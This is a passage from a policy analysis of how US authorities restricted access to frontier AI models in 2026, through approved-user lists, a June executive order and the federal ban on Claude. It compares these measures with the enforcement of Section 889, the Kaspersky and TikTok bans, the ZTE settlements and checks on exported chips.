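CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Other developers therefore can't learn from the case how to get their own models approved for release.

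| | Mythos 5 from 26 June | GPT-5.6 from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Exemption from an export licence requirement | Request from two White House offices |
| Approved organisations | More than 100 | About 20 |
| Who could change the list | Lutnick, at any time | OpenAI, in consultation with officials |
| Risk in serving someone else | Criminal or civil penalties, if the user was a foreign person | No known legal penalty |
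| What ended the restriction | Withdrawal of the licence requirement on 30 June, though access stayed limited | General release on 9 July |

### The June executive order

Both lists were improvised while officials were still designing a regular process. President Trump had ordered that process on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set it up with other departments. One part is a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities, after which the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". The other is a voluntary framework for developers.

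Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The government would then see the model before early testers such as Cisco. The order defines covered models by ability rather than by name, so a preview as capable as Mythos Preview could qualify even if the developer never sold it.

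The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, and officials went through it with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. No public version is known as of early December.

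Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed on the August meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. An approved-user list would be useless for those anyway, because the developer can't take back a copy from someone who isn't on the list. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this also excludes the Chinese open models that worry Washington most.

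During the 30-day review, the framework reportedly requires secure storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes these to be the developer's employees, which would restrict a company's internal use of its newest model. But the executive order mentions insider risk and confidentiality as conditions on the government's access, so the limits may instead apply to officials who might leak the model. If so, the logs would protect the developer and record little about who uses the model inside the company.

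### Making a list enforceable

With a list, it is enough to check whether each account belongs to an approved organisation, which is easier than checking each user's nationality. Inspectors also know which organisations to check. They could visit all 20 or so GPT-5.6 partners. For the longer Mythos 5 list, an authority would probably inspect a sample and check everyone's logs.

Suppose a restricted model's logs record replies to 130 accounts in one week, and 124 of those accounts clearly belong to listed organisations. The authority has only six to investigate. One might be the developer's own test account, two might belong to a listed bank's Canadian subsidiary, and another to a consultancy working for a listed power company. The last two might have no connection with anyone on the list, which would make them the most likely breaches. Whether the subsidiary's and the consultancy's use is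 also a breach depends on how officials wrote the list.

Large companies often employ foreign staff through local subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. If Annex A named only the parent bank, an engineer in Toronto might not have been an employee of a listed organisation. An authority could name each subsidiary, or include every company that a listed organisation owns outright. The second rule is simpler but would approve companies that officials have never reviewed. It should also require organisations to report sales and mergers, or a subsidiary could keep its access after a foreign buyer takes it over.

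Because foreign employees were exempt, a bank on the list didn't have to check its staff's nationality, but it still had to tell employees from contractors. It couldn't do this by badge or company email address, because contractors often have both. The safest arrangement is to give each user a separate login, record who employs them, and cancel the login when their work ends. An authority could then allow named contractors, which would be better than having a security team share its passwords with them.

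Every list also needs a procedure for adding and removing organisations. The public accounts of the 26 June letter describe no way for an unlisted organisation to apply, or for one that Lutnick removed to object. A water company refused access should at least be told why and which official it can appeal to. In an emergency, the authority could remove an organisation first and hear its objection afterwards. It would also have to record when each change took effect and when the developer learned of it. Otherwise, a reply sent to an organisation ten minutes after its removal could look like a violation even if Anthropic had not yet read the email announcing the change.

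Cloud platforms need the current list too, along with the account numbers for each name. Publishing the list would let employees and rival companies notice an unapproved user, but it would also tell attackers whose accounts are worth breaking into. A sensible compromise would be to publish the rules for joining and the number of organisations, and give the names only to those who enforce the list.

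Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns that controlling use rather than technology makes companies gatekeepers, even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. A government list of approved users reduces that problem when access is granted, because the developer no longer decides alone who gets it. But the developer still has to notice if an approved customer, possibly one of its largest, starts misusing the model.

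### Licensing without published criteria

Critics from different political camps say these arrangements amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary system of approval. Conner makes the fullest version of the objection in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the June order on Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, so OpenAI's consent to a request two weeks later was voluntary "in name only".

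Conner's main worry is favouritism. If the criteria and the list are both secret, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while a competitor launches. Both cases are hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that either has happened. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts.

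Some smaller developers complained to Nolan that customers might choose closed models because they seemed "government-approved". Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

Officials reply that there is no licence. After reports that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order as barring mandatory licensing. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass also defended the speed of the process, saying the department had dealt with Mythos 5 "in just two weeks".

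The order's text only partly supports the official. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but it does not ban such licensing, and it leaves departments' other legal powers intact. Conner therefore overstates his case when he calls the June export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. Trump had not given up the department's export powers, even if the word "voluntary" suggested otherwise.

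The critics' case is stronger on the facts. Anthropic needed an export licence for 18 days. Lutnick wrote, in the post that Fox Business quoted, that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI was under no legal requirement, but it held back a finished product at the government's request while a competitor's was shut down. The informality also makes the practice harder to challenge, because a request gives a court much less to stop than a mandatory permit system would. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop such a system if it had no basis in statute.

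There is a decent case for keeping parts of the review process secret. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. Those risks justify classifying the benchmark, but not hiding who may apply for early access, how long a review lasts, or which official decides. OpenAI would have told a power company turned away from the GPT-5.6 preview that the limits were the government's idea, while the White House would have said the decision was OpenAI's.

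## Bans that bind customers, distributors and hosts

With an approved-user list, the developer still has to keep everyone else out. Four other US restrictions left much of the enforcement to companies that bought, resold or hosted the restricted product. Section 889, on Chinese network equipment, and the 2026 ban on Claude worked through federal contracts. The bans on Kaspersky's antivirus software and on TikTok covered the whole US market.

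| Restriction | Who had to act | Main deadlines | Penalty | How anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Federal agencies and their contractors | August 2019 for purchases, August 2020 for contractors' own use | Lost contracts; damages for false statements | Mostly contractors' own statements |
| Claude ban | Federal agencies and defence contractors | At once, or within about six months at the Pentagon | Lost defence business | Each agency removed its own access; no public audit |
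| Kaspersky | Kaspersky and its resellers | 20 July 2024 for new sales, 29 September 2024 for updates and resale | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches | No public audit |
| TikTok | App stores and hosting companies | 19 January 2025 | Up to $5,000 per US user | Anyone could see whether the app worked |

### Section 889 and the "reasonable inquiry"

Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill because it feared that China could spy through equipment made by Chinese companies. The section covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers cameras and other equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera when used for security purposes.

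Federal agencies have been barred from buying this equipment since August 2019. Since August 2020, they have also been barred from contracting with any company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the company uses that system only for non-government work. A paint manufacturer whose office network depends on a Huawei router could therefore lose a contract to supply the Navy, although the section places no duty on Huawei itself.

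Before winning a contract, a company must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it uses the equipment and state the result. The inquiry has to cover the information the company already has about who made its equipment, but it doesn't require an internal or outside audit. If it finds covered equipment while working on a contract, it has one business day to report it and ten more to explain what it is doing about it.

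A contractor must pass on to its subcontractors the ban on supplying the equipment to the government and the duty to report such equipment, but it need not pass on the ban on using it. The paint manufacturer's own suppliers can therefore keep using their Huawei routers.

A company that gives a false statement can lose its contract, be barred from future ones, and have to pay three times the government's losses. This gives companies a good reason to be honest about what they know but little reason to find out more, because an honest company with poor purchasing records may find nothing.

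Published checks have found gaps in enforcement. In 2023 the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's buying, found that contractors were still offering prohibited items through its purchasing schedules. GSA had relied on contractors' statements and a program that scanned its online catalogue. The inspector general also found that GSA had not done enough about repeat offenders and had no process for telling agencies that they had bought something prohibited. In 2021, TechCrunch reported that at least three federal agencies had bought surveillance equipment from Lorex, a brand that Dahua then owned but whose boxes did not carry Dahua's name.

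Nobody seems to have audited a representative sample of contractors, so the share of wrong statements is unknown. Published cases show that some prohibited equipment gets through when contractors' statements are the only check, even though the equipment is physical and someone can find and unplug it.

Removing the equipment has been slow and expensive. Under a separate 2020 law, the government pays small telephone and internet companies to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks. The companies asked for about $5.6 billion, and the Federal Communications Commission accepted about $5 billion as reasonable. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the commission could at first cover about 40% of each company's approved costs. Congress added the remaining $3 billion or so in December 2024. The companies generally knew which towers held the equipment, but many couldn't afford to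 remove it.

### The federal ban on Claude

In June, the government imposed a duty on Anthropic but not on its customers. Four months earlier, it had told customers to stop using Claude while expecting Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon during the transition.

In a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published his own post about an hour later. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both posts and the documents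 that followed.

The documents differed on what contractors had to do. Hegseth's post barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" on 3 March had a much narrower legal effect. It kept Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Two days later, a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the prohibition to all contracts with the defence industry.

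A company that sews boots for the Army and writes its advertisements with Claude would have breached Hegseth's post but not the formal designation. Its lawyers could have argued either way about whether the memo covered this use. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, summarises Anthropic's position that the designation could apply only to the use of Claude in defence contracts. It also raises the possibility that contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude.

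#### What agencies and contractors switched off

Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies, on the day of Trump's post. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that GSA had also ended the discount deal that made Claude available across government and removed Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of the post, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

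These steps were fairly easy because each agency controlled its own network and accounts. Contractors had a harder time. The court's order quotes trade associations whose members had "no clear guidance" on what to do about Claude-assisted work already in their products. A contractor can cancel a subscription quickly, but it may have no record of which parts of a program Claude wrote two years ago, and none of the orders made clear whether such earlier work mattered.

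The effects spread beyond defence. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Some of this was probably caution rather than compliance, since a company that depends on government work may not want to risk violating an unclear ban.

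The published record describes no inspections of contractors and no penalties for those that kept using Claude. The agencies' emails and alerts are good evidence that they gave the instructions, but weaker evidence that every copy and connection was removed.

#### A copy the developer could not switch off

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but later dropped that argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that once it had delivered a model for use on the Pentagon's systems, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the Pentagon's prompts. The government still worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

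If the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to switch off those copies, Anthropic would have had to ask the Pentagon or its contractors to do it, just as it has to ask AWS. The February ban instead put the duty on the organisations that could carry it out. The courts have disagreed on whether the government had good grounds for the ban.

#### Use that continued

Some government agencies were adopting Anthropic's newest models while the ban was in dispute. The court's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by about April. Alder (2026), in *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, notes that such reports complicated the government's claim that Anthropic was a threat.

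NASA's use is easy to explain, because a court had suspended the government-wide ban on 26 March. The NSA's is more surprising, because the agency belongs to the Pentagon. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that some of the agency had lost that model. Mythos 5 had come out only on 9 June, so those offices must have got it more than three months after Hegseth's designation. (The export shutdown of 12 June makes it hard to tell how much the designation had to do with the loss.)

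None of this proves that anyone broke the rules. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Claude, and the designation restricted purchases, whereas Anthropic provided some of its cybersecurity help for free. But the government will have a harder time persuading contractors to remove Claude if its own intelligence agency is installing a newer version.

#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the ban on 26 March. GSA then withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's products to its chat service and purchasing schedule. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. As MeriTalk reported, that left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts.

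Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The statute at issue, section 3252 of title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and requires the Pentagon to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The record did not show which other measures the Pentagon had considered. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts by lawful means.

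A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, while Lutnick described the company and Trump as "in tune" (Alder, 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Act's definition of a supply chain risk includes acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority decided that this did not require bad intent, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the court relied on built-in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

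Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, warns that any supplier with firm licence terms could now become a "risk". That worry seems fair, because most software comes with terms that a customer might later find inconvenient.

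The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. No decision is known as of early December. Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic's civilian business and its customers' ordinary dealings with it, but the designation the appeals court upheld still keeps Claude out of the defence contracts it covers.

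Civilian agencies have meanwhile bought more access to Claude. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA signed a new agreement on 27 October giving these agencies 40% off Claude with no minimum purchase. The discount also covers state and local governments and will extend to purchases through cloud providers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026). The company says weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February, the month of the ban.

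A contractor with both civilian and military customers now has to keep its civilian use of Claude separate from its military work. It may use Claude at a government discount on a Treasury project and have to prove that the same engineers did not use it on a Navy project. Separate accounts for each project would help, although an engineer could still copy code written by Claude from one project to the other.

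### Kaspersky's staged withdrawal

The Commerce Department's ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, was much more orderly. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer and receives new instructions from its maker every day. In June 2024, the department decided that the Russian government could exploit this. It imposed the ban under a power over foreign technology that it had never before used to ban a company's products.

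Kaspersky had to stop making new sales to Americans on 20 July 2024. It could keep updating existing customers' software until 29 September, which gave those customers about 100 days from the announcement to find a replacement. From then on, other companies could no longer resell the software, build it into their own products or license it for those purposes. Shops with unsold copies and companies that sold Kaspersky's technology inside products with other names therefore had public notice of the deadline.

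The ban placed no legal duty on users. The department urged them to switch and warned that they would bear the risk if they did not, but did not threaten them with penalties. A company that broke the ban faced civil fines of about $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. A wilful breach could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

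Leaving users alone was sensible, since the department could not have inspected a million or so home computers. It also didn't need to, because antivirus software gets less useful every week without updates for new viruses, and most people would eventually replace it.

Kaspersky closed its US business and arranged for an American company, Pango, to take over about a million customers. From 19 September, Kaspersky's software on many Windows computers removed itself and installed Pango's product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some were alarmed to find a program they had never heard of on their computers.

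The transfer probably removed more copies than a warning would have. It worked because the department had left the update channel open for ten more days. The company used the same power to install software that officials had suspected it of abusing, apparently without any public check on the result. The department could hardly have allowed this if it had feared an immediate attack.

No public audit shows how many resellers stopped on time or how many users kept an old copy. Anyone could easily check whether large shops and Kaspersky's own website were still selling the software. Copies inside other companies' products would have been harder to find, for the same reason that Lorex cameras were.

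### TikTok and the companies that kept it online

In April 2024, when the video app TikTok had about 170 million American users, Congress passed a law giving its Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's US business. Without a sale, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok after that date, and hosting companies could not provide services that allowed others to do so. These bans applied to Apple, Google and Oracle, which American courts could reach more easily than ByteDance.

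Users faced no penalty, but a company that violated the ban could owe up to $5,000 for each American user who got or kept access as a result. For a company serving all 170 million American users, the maximum would have been $850 billion. A court would probably not impose that much, but a hosting company's lawyers could not ignore the possibility.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went dark in the United States late the next evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Trump, who was about to take office, but TikTok said this wasn't enough assurance for the companies it relied on. The service began to return around midday on 19 January, after Trump promised an order delaying enforcement and said companies that helped TikTok would not be liable.

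Oracle and the other hosts accepted that promise within hours. Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their stores until 13 February, after the Justice Department had written to reassure them. For nearly four weeks, people could use TikTok if they already had it but could not install it on a new phone. The law bound both the hosts and the app stores, which differed only in how much legal risk they would take.

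Trump signed the order on his first day in office, and extended the delay in April, June and September. Letters published that July showed that the Attorney General had told several technology companies she was giving up any claim against them for supporting TikTok. It is doubtful whether a President can suspend a law this way. The government normally has five years to sue, so a later administration might do so and test whether the letters are binding. None of the companies seems to have paid a penalty.

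In late September 2025, Trump approved the outline of a sale and delayed enforcement for another 120 days. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. A new American company took over the US app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15% of the company, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle hosts Americans' data and is responsible for checking that the new company keeps its security promises. Oracle understands the systems, but it also owns part of the business it checks and earns money from hosting it.

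The duty on hosts was effective for the few hours when they believed the government might enforce it. The law stayed the same for the following year, but its effect depended on whether companies trusted a promise not to enforce it. Supporters of the delay can reasonably say that the threat still produced a sale, but the sale came a year late, and the risk Congress had described remained during that year.

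### Where the duty would fall for a hosted model

The cloud platforms that run Fable 5 are the nearest equivalents of TikTok's hosts. The June letter did not bind them directly. A law that did would require them to restrict their copies of the model without waiting for a request from Anthropic. It could also cover copies such as the Pentagon's.

The comparison with TikTok is weaker for detection. Millions of people notice when TikTok returns, because it has one name and everyone sees the same app. Far fewer people would notice a restricted model inside a vendor's claims software. A penalty counted per user would also be hard to calculate, because one business account may serve a single programmer or 50,000 employees.

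Section 889 has the opposite weakness because it puts the duty on customers, who may not know what they are using. The insurer in Chicago could make a "reasonable inquiry" by searching its purchasing records and truthfully state that it had found no Fable 5, because the vendor had chosen the model and never mentioned it. Asking the insurer to sign the same statement every year would not help much. The rule would need to make the vendor disclose which models its product can call, including fallbacks, and tell the insurer when the list changes.

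Once a customer has that information, it can act more easily than the small telephone companies could, because removing a hosted model requires no work on physical equipment. An agency can block a model in an afternoon, as several did with Claude in February. The years that the telephone companies needed are therefore a poor guide to how long a bank needs to stop sending prompts, though they may be a better guide to how long it needs to replace a model that its other software depends on.

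Kaspersky's dates would not transfer directly to a hosted model either. Users had Kaspersky's software on their own machines, so the department could stop updates and let old copies become less useful as they went out of date. A hosted model works fully until the operator stops it. To give a hospital 100 days to change, an authority would have to let the operator keep serving it the full model during that time. That is acceptable for a slow risk of spying, but not for a risk that could cause harm this week.

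Downloaded weights resemble Kaspersky's software more closely, since they sit on the user's own disk, but they don't need updates to stay useful. Antivirus software becomes less effective without information on new viruses, while a model that can find flaws in a ten-year-old control system will find them just as well next year. Stopping supply without restricting users worked tolerably for Kaspersky, but it would leave a dangerous model in the hands of everyone who had already copied it.

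The February ban covered Anthropic's products in general, which avoided one problem with the June order. No one could keep Mythos Preview by arguing that only Mythos 5 was on the list. Section 889 similarly covers the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, which is why it applied to Lorex. But a ban on a whole company also removes products that nobody considers dangerous. A hospital that had to give up Fable 5 because of the model's hacking abilities would also lose the older Claude model it could have used instead.

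## Export settlements, recalls and deletion orders that include a compliance check

There is little public evidence of who obeyed the bans on Kaspersky and Claude, partly because the government never required anyone to provide it. Some other American orders include a compliance check from the start. After the Chinese company ZTE lied to the Commerce Department, it had to accept a compliance coordinator chosen by the department for a ten-year term. US officials also visit foreign buyers of advanced chips, have companies count the customers who respond to a recall, and make companies swear they have deleted an AI model.

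### How ZTE's false statements came to light

ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment, admitted in March 2017 to 380 violations of US export rules, committed while it supplied Iran and North Korea with US equipment. Ninety-six of the violations involved obstructing the investigation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE formed a team in early 2016 to destroy records of its Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000. ZTE also deceived its own outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed its false statements on to investigators.

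The 2017 settlement included a civil penalty of $661 million, but ZTE would not have to pay $300 million of that if it complied with the settlement for seven years. The bureau also issued but suspended a denial order that would bar ZTE from receiving American exports for up to seven years. In return, ZTE promised to submit six audit reports and answer the bureau's questions truthfully.

This settlement failed because ZTE lied about disciplining staff. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the government that it had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees involved in the violations. On 2 February 2018, the bureau asked for a status report on everyone named in the letters, including their job titles, pay and bonuses. On 6 March, ZTE's lawyers admitted in a phone call that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had not sent the reprimands described in the first letter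 until about a month after the bureau's request, and all but one of the employees in question had received their 2016 bonuses.

The bureau found this out by requesting pay records, without an informant or a raid. ZTE kept those records for its own purposes, and they should have matched its letters. The bureau had received the first audit report in January, but an audit of a company's exports might never look at bonuses. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) stated that ZTE reported the false statements only after the request for documents.

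ZTE asked for time to investigate internally. It argued that it would have been irrational to risk ruin just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting some bonuses. The official deciding the case answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation, and that a further fine of $300 million was unlikely to reform a company that had already paid $892 million. On 15 April he activated the denial order for the full seven years.

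That order also forbade anyone to export American items to ZTE, help it acquire them, or install, repair or test the ones it had. The bureau had to publish the order in the Federal Register, so a chipmaker could read exactly what it was forbidden to do. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was confidential and gave other companies no such notice.

By 9 May, ZTE was telling investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). Four days later, President Trump announced that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. He did this against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2018). The penalty lasted only about three months because it was so severe.

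### The second ZTE settlement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, signed in June 2018, made ZTE pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE made the deposit, according to the department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

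The bureau can take all or part of the escrow money if ZTE breaks a condition of its probation, so it can penalize a smaller breach without stopping the company again. It also holds a new ten-year denial order in reserve, and ZTE has given up the right to appeal if the bureau activates it.

ZTE had to replace its whole board and senior leadership within 30 days. It also had to hire a "special compliance coordinator" chosen by the bureau and pay for the coordinator's staff, which was expected to number at least six. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced in August that the coordinator would be Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor.

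The coordinator reports equally to the bureau and to ZTE's chief executive and board. ZTE must give him access to its staff, records and systems, and cannot use legal privilege to keep his documents from the government. It may not hire him or his staff until five years after the order ends, which removes one reason for them to be lenient.

The settlement raised the number of audits to nine. For the last six, which the coordinator carries out, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify under penalty of perjury that the company is complying. They certify this only to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry", so an honest mistake is not perjury. American officials may also check how ZTE uses American goods in China, without being bound by the two governments' usual understanding about such visits. A company that buys ZTE takes on all these duties.

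It is hard to tell how well this has worked. The term of a separate, court-appointed monitor was extended from three years to five because of the false letters, according to Taipei Times (2022). In March 2022 the judge ruled in ZTE's favour over its probation, despite an allegation of visa fraud. The bureau's own coordinator serves until 2028, but the settlement does not require anyone to publish his reports.

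### Inspecting chips abroad

The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them through companies in other countries. The main safeguard is the end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork and being used as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks "a critical element" of its work.

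Few people are available to do the checks. In June 2025 the bureau had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). They worked from nine locations, and one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. The 25 overseas enforcement officials that Kessler reported in July 2026 may include staff in other jobs. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. But the bureau spent most of the recent increases on controls against Russia and on a new office for technology supply chains.

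A case made public in March 2026 illustrates what these officers may face. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes charges against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a South-East Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these went on to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million worth allegedly left in a few weeks of spring 2025.

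The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide from inspectors that the real servers were gone. The manufacturer's compliance team audited a warehouse in August 2025. The defendants later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. The charges describe this as an "attempt to pass" the inspection and don't establish whether it worked.

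On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the case, alleging that he had hidden the real buyers behind companies he owned. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro and reports that the co-founder is awaiting trial.

Other cases also involve people an authority might have expected to help with checks. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). American authorities later arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over $300 million worth of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that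 US officials found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. These are mostly allegations, but they are a good reason not to accept a seller's paperwork as proof of where its goods went.

### Asking a chip where it is

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to put the first requirements in place (Legis1). The check could be an inspection, a statement by the company, or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

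The signal method relies on timing. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away and cannot be in China. If the response takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes most of China. But a congested network could also delay a response from a chip in Singapore, so the method is much better at ruling out that a chip is in China than at showing that it is there.

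Dunlap, a former agent of the bureau, expects many such false alarms, each of which officials would have to investigate. He told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that paperwork and end-use checks were a more realistic way to trace chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a House Democrat who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this.

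*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since in July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among the three bills expected to be attached.

A chip is easier to check than a copy of a model's weights because it can only be in one place. If smugglers send 500 servers to China, an inspector can see that 500 are missing from the warehouse, which is why the defendants allegedly needed replicas. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so counting the files won't reveal that a copy was made.

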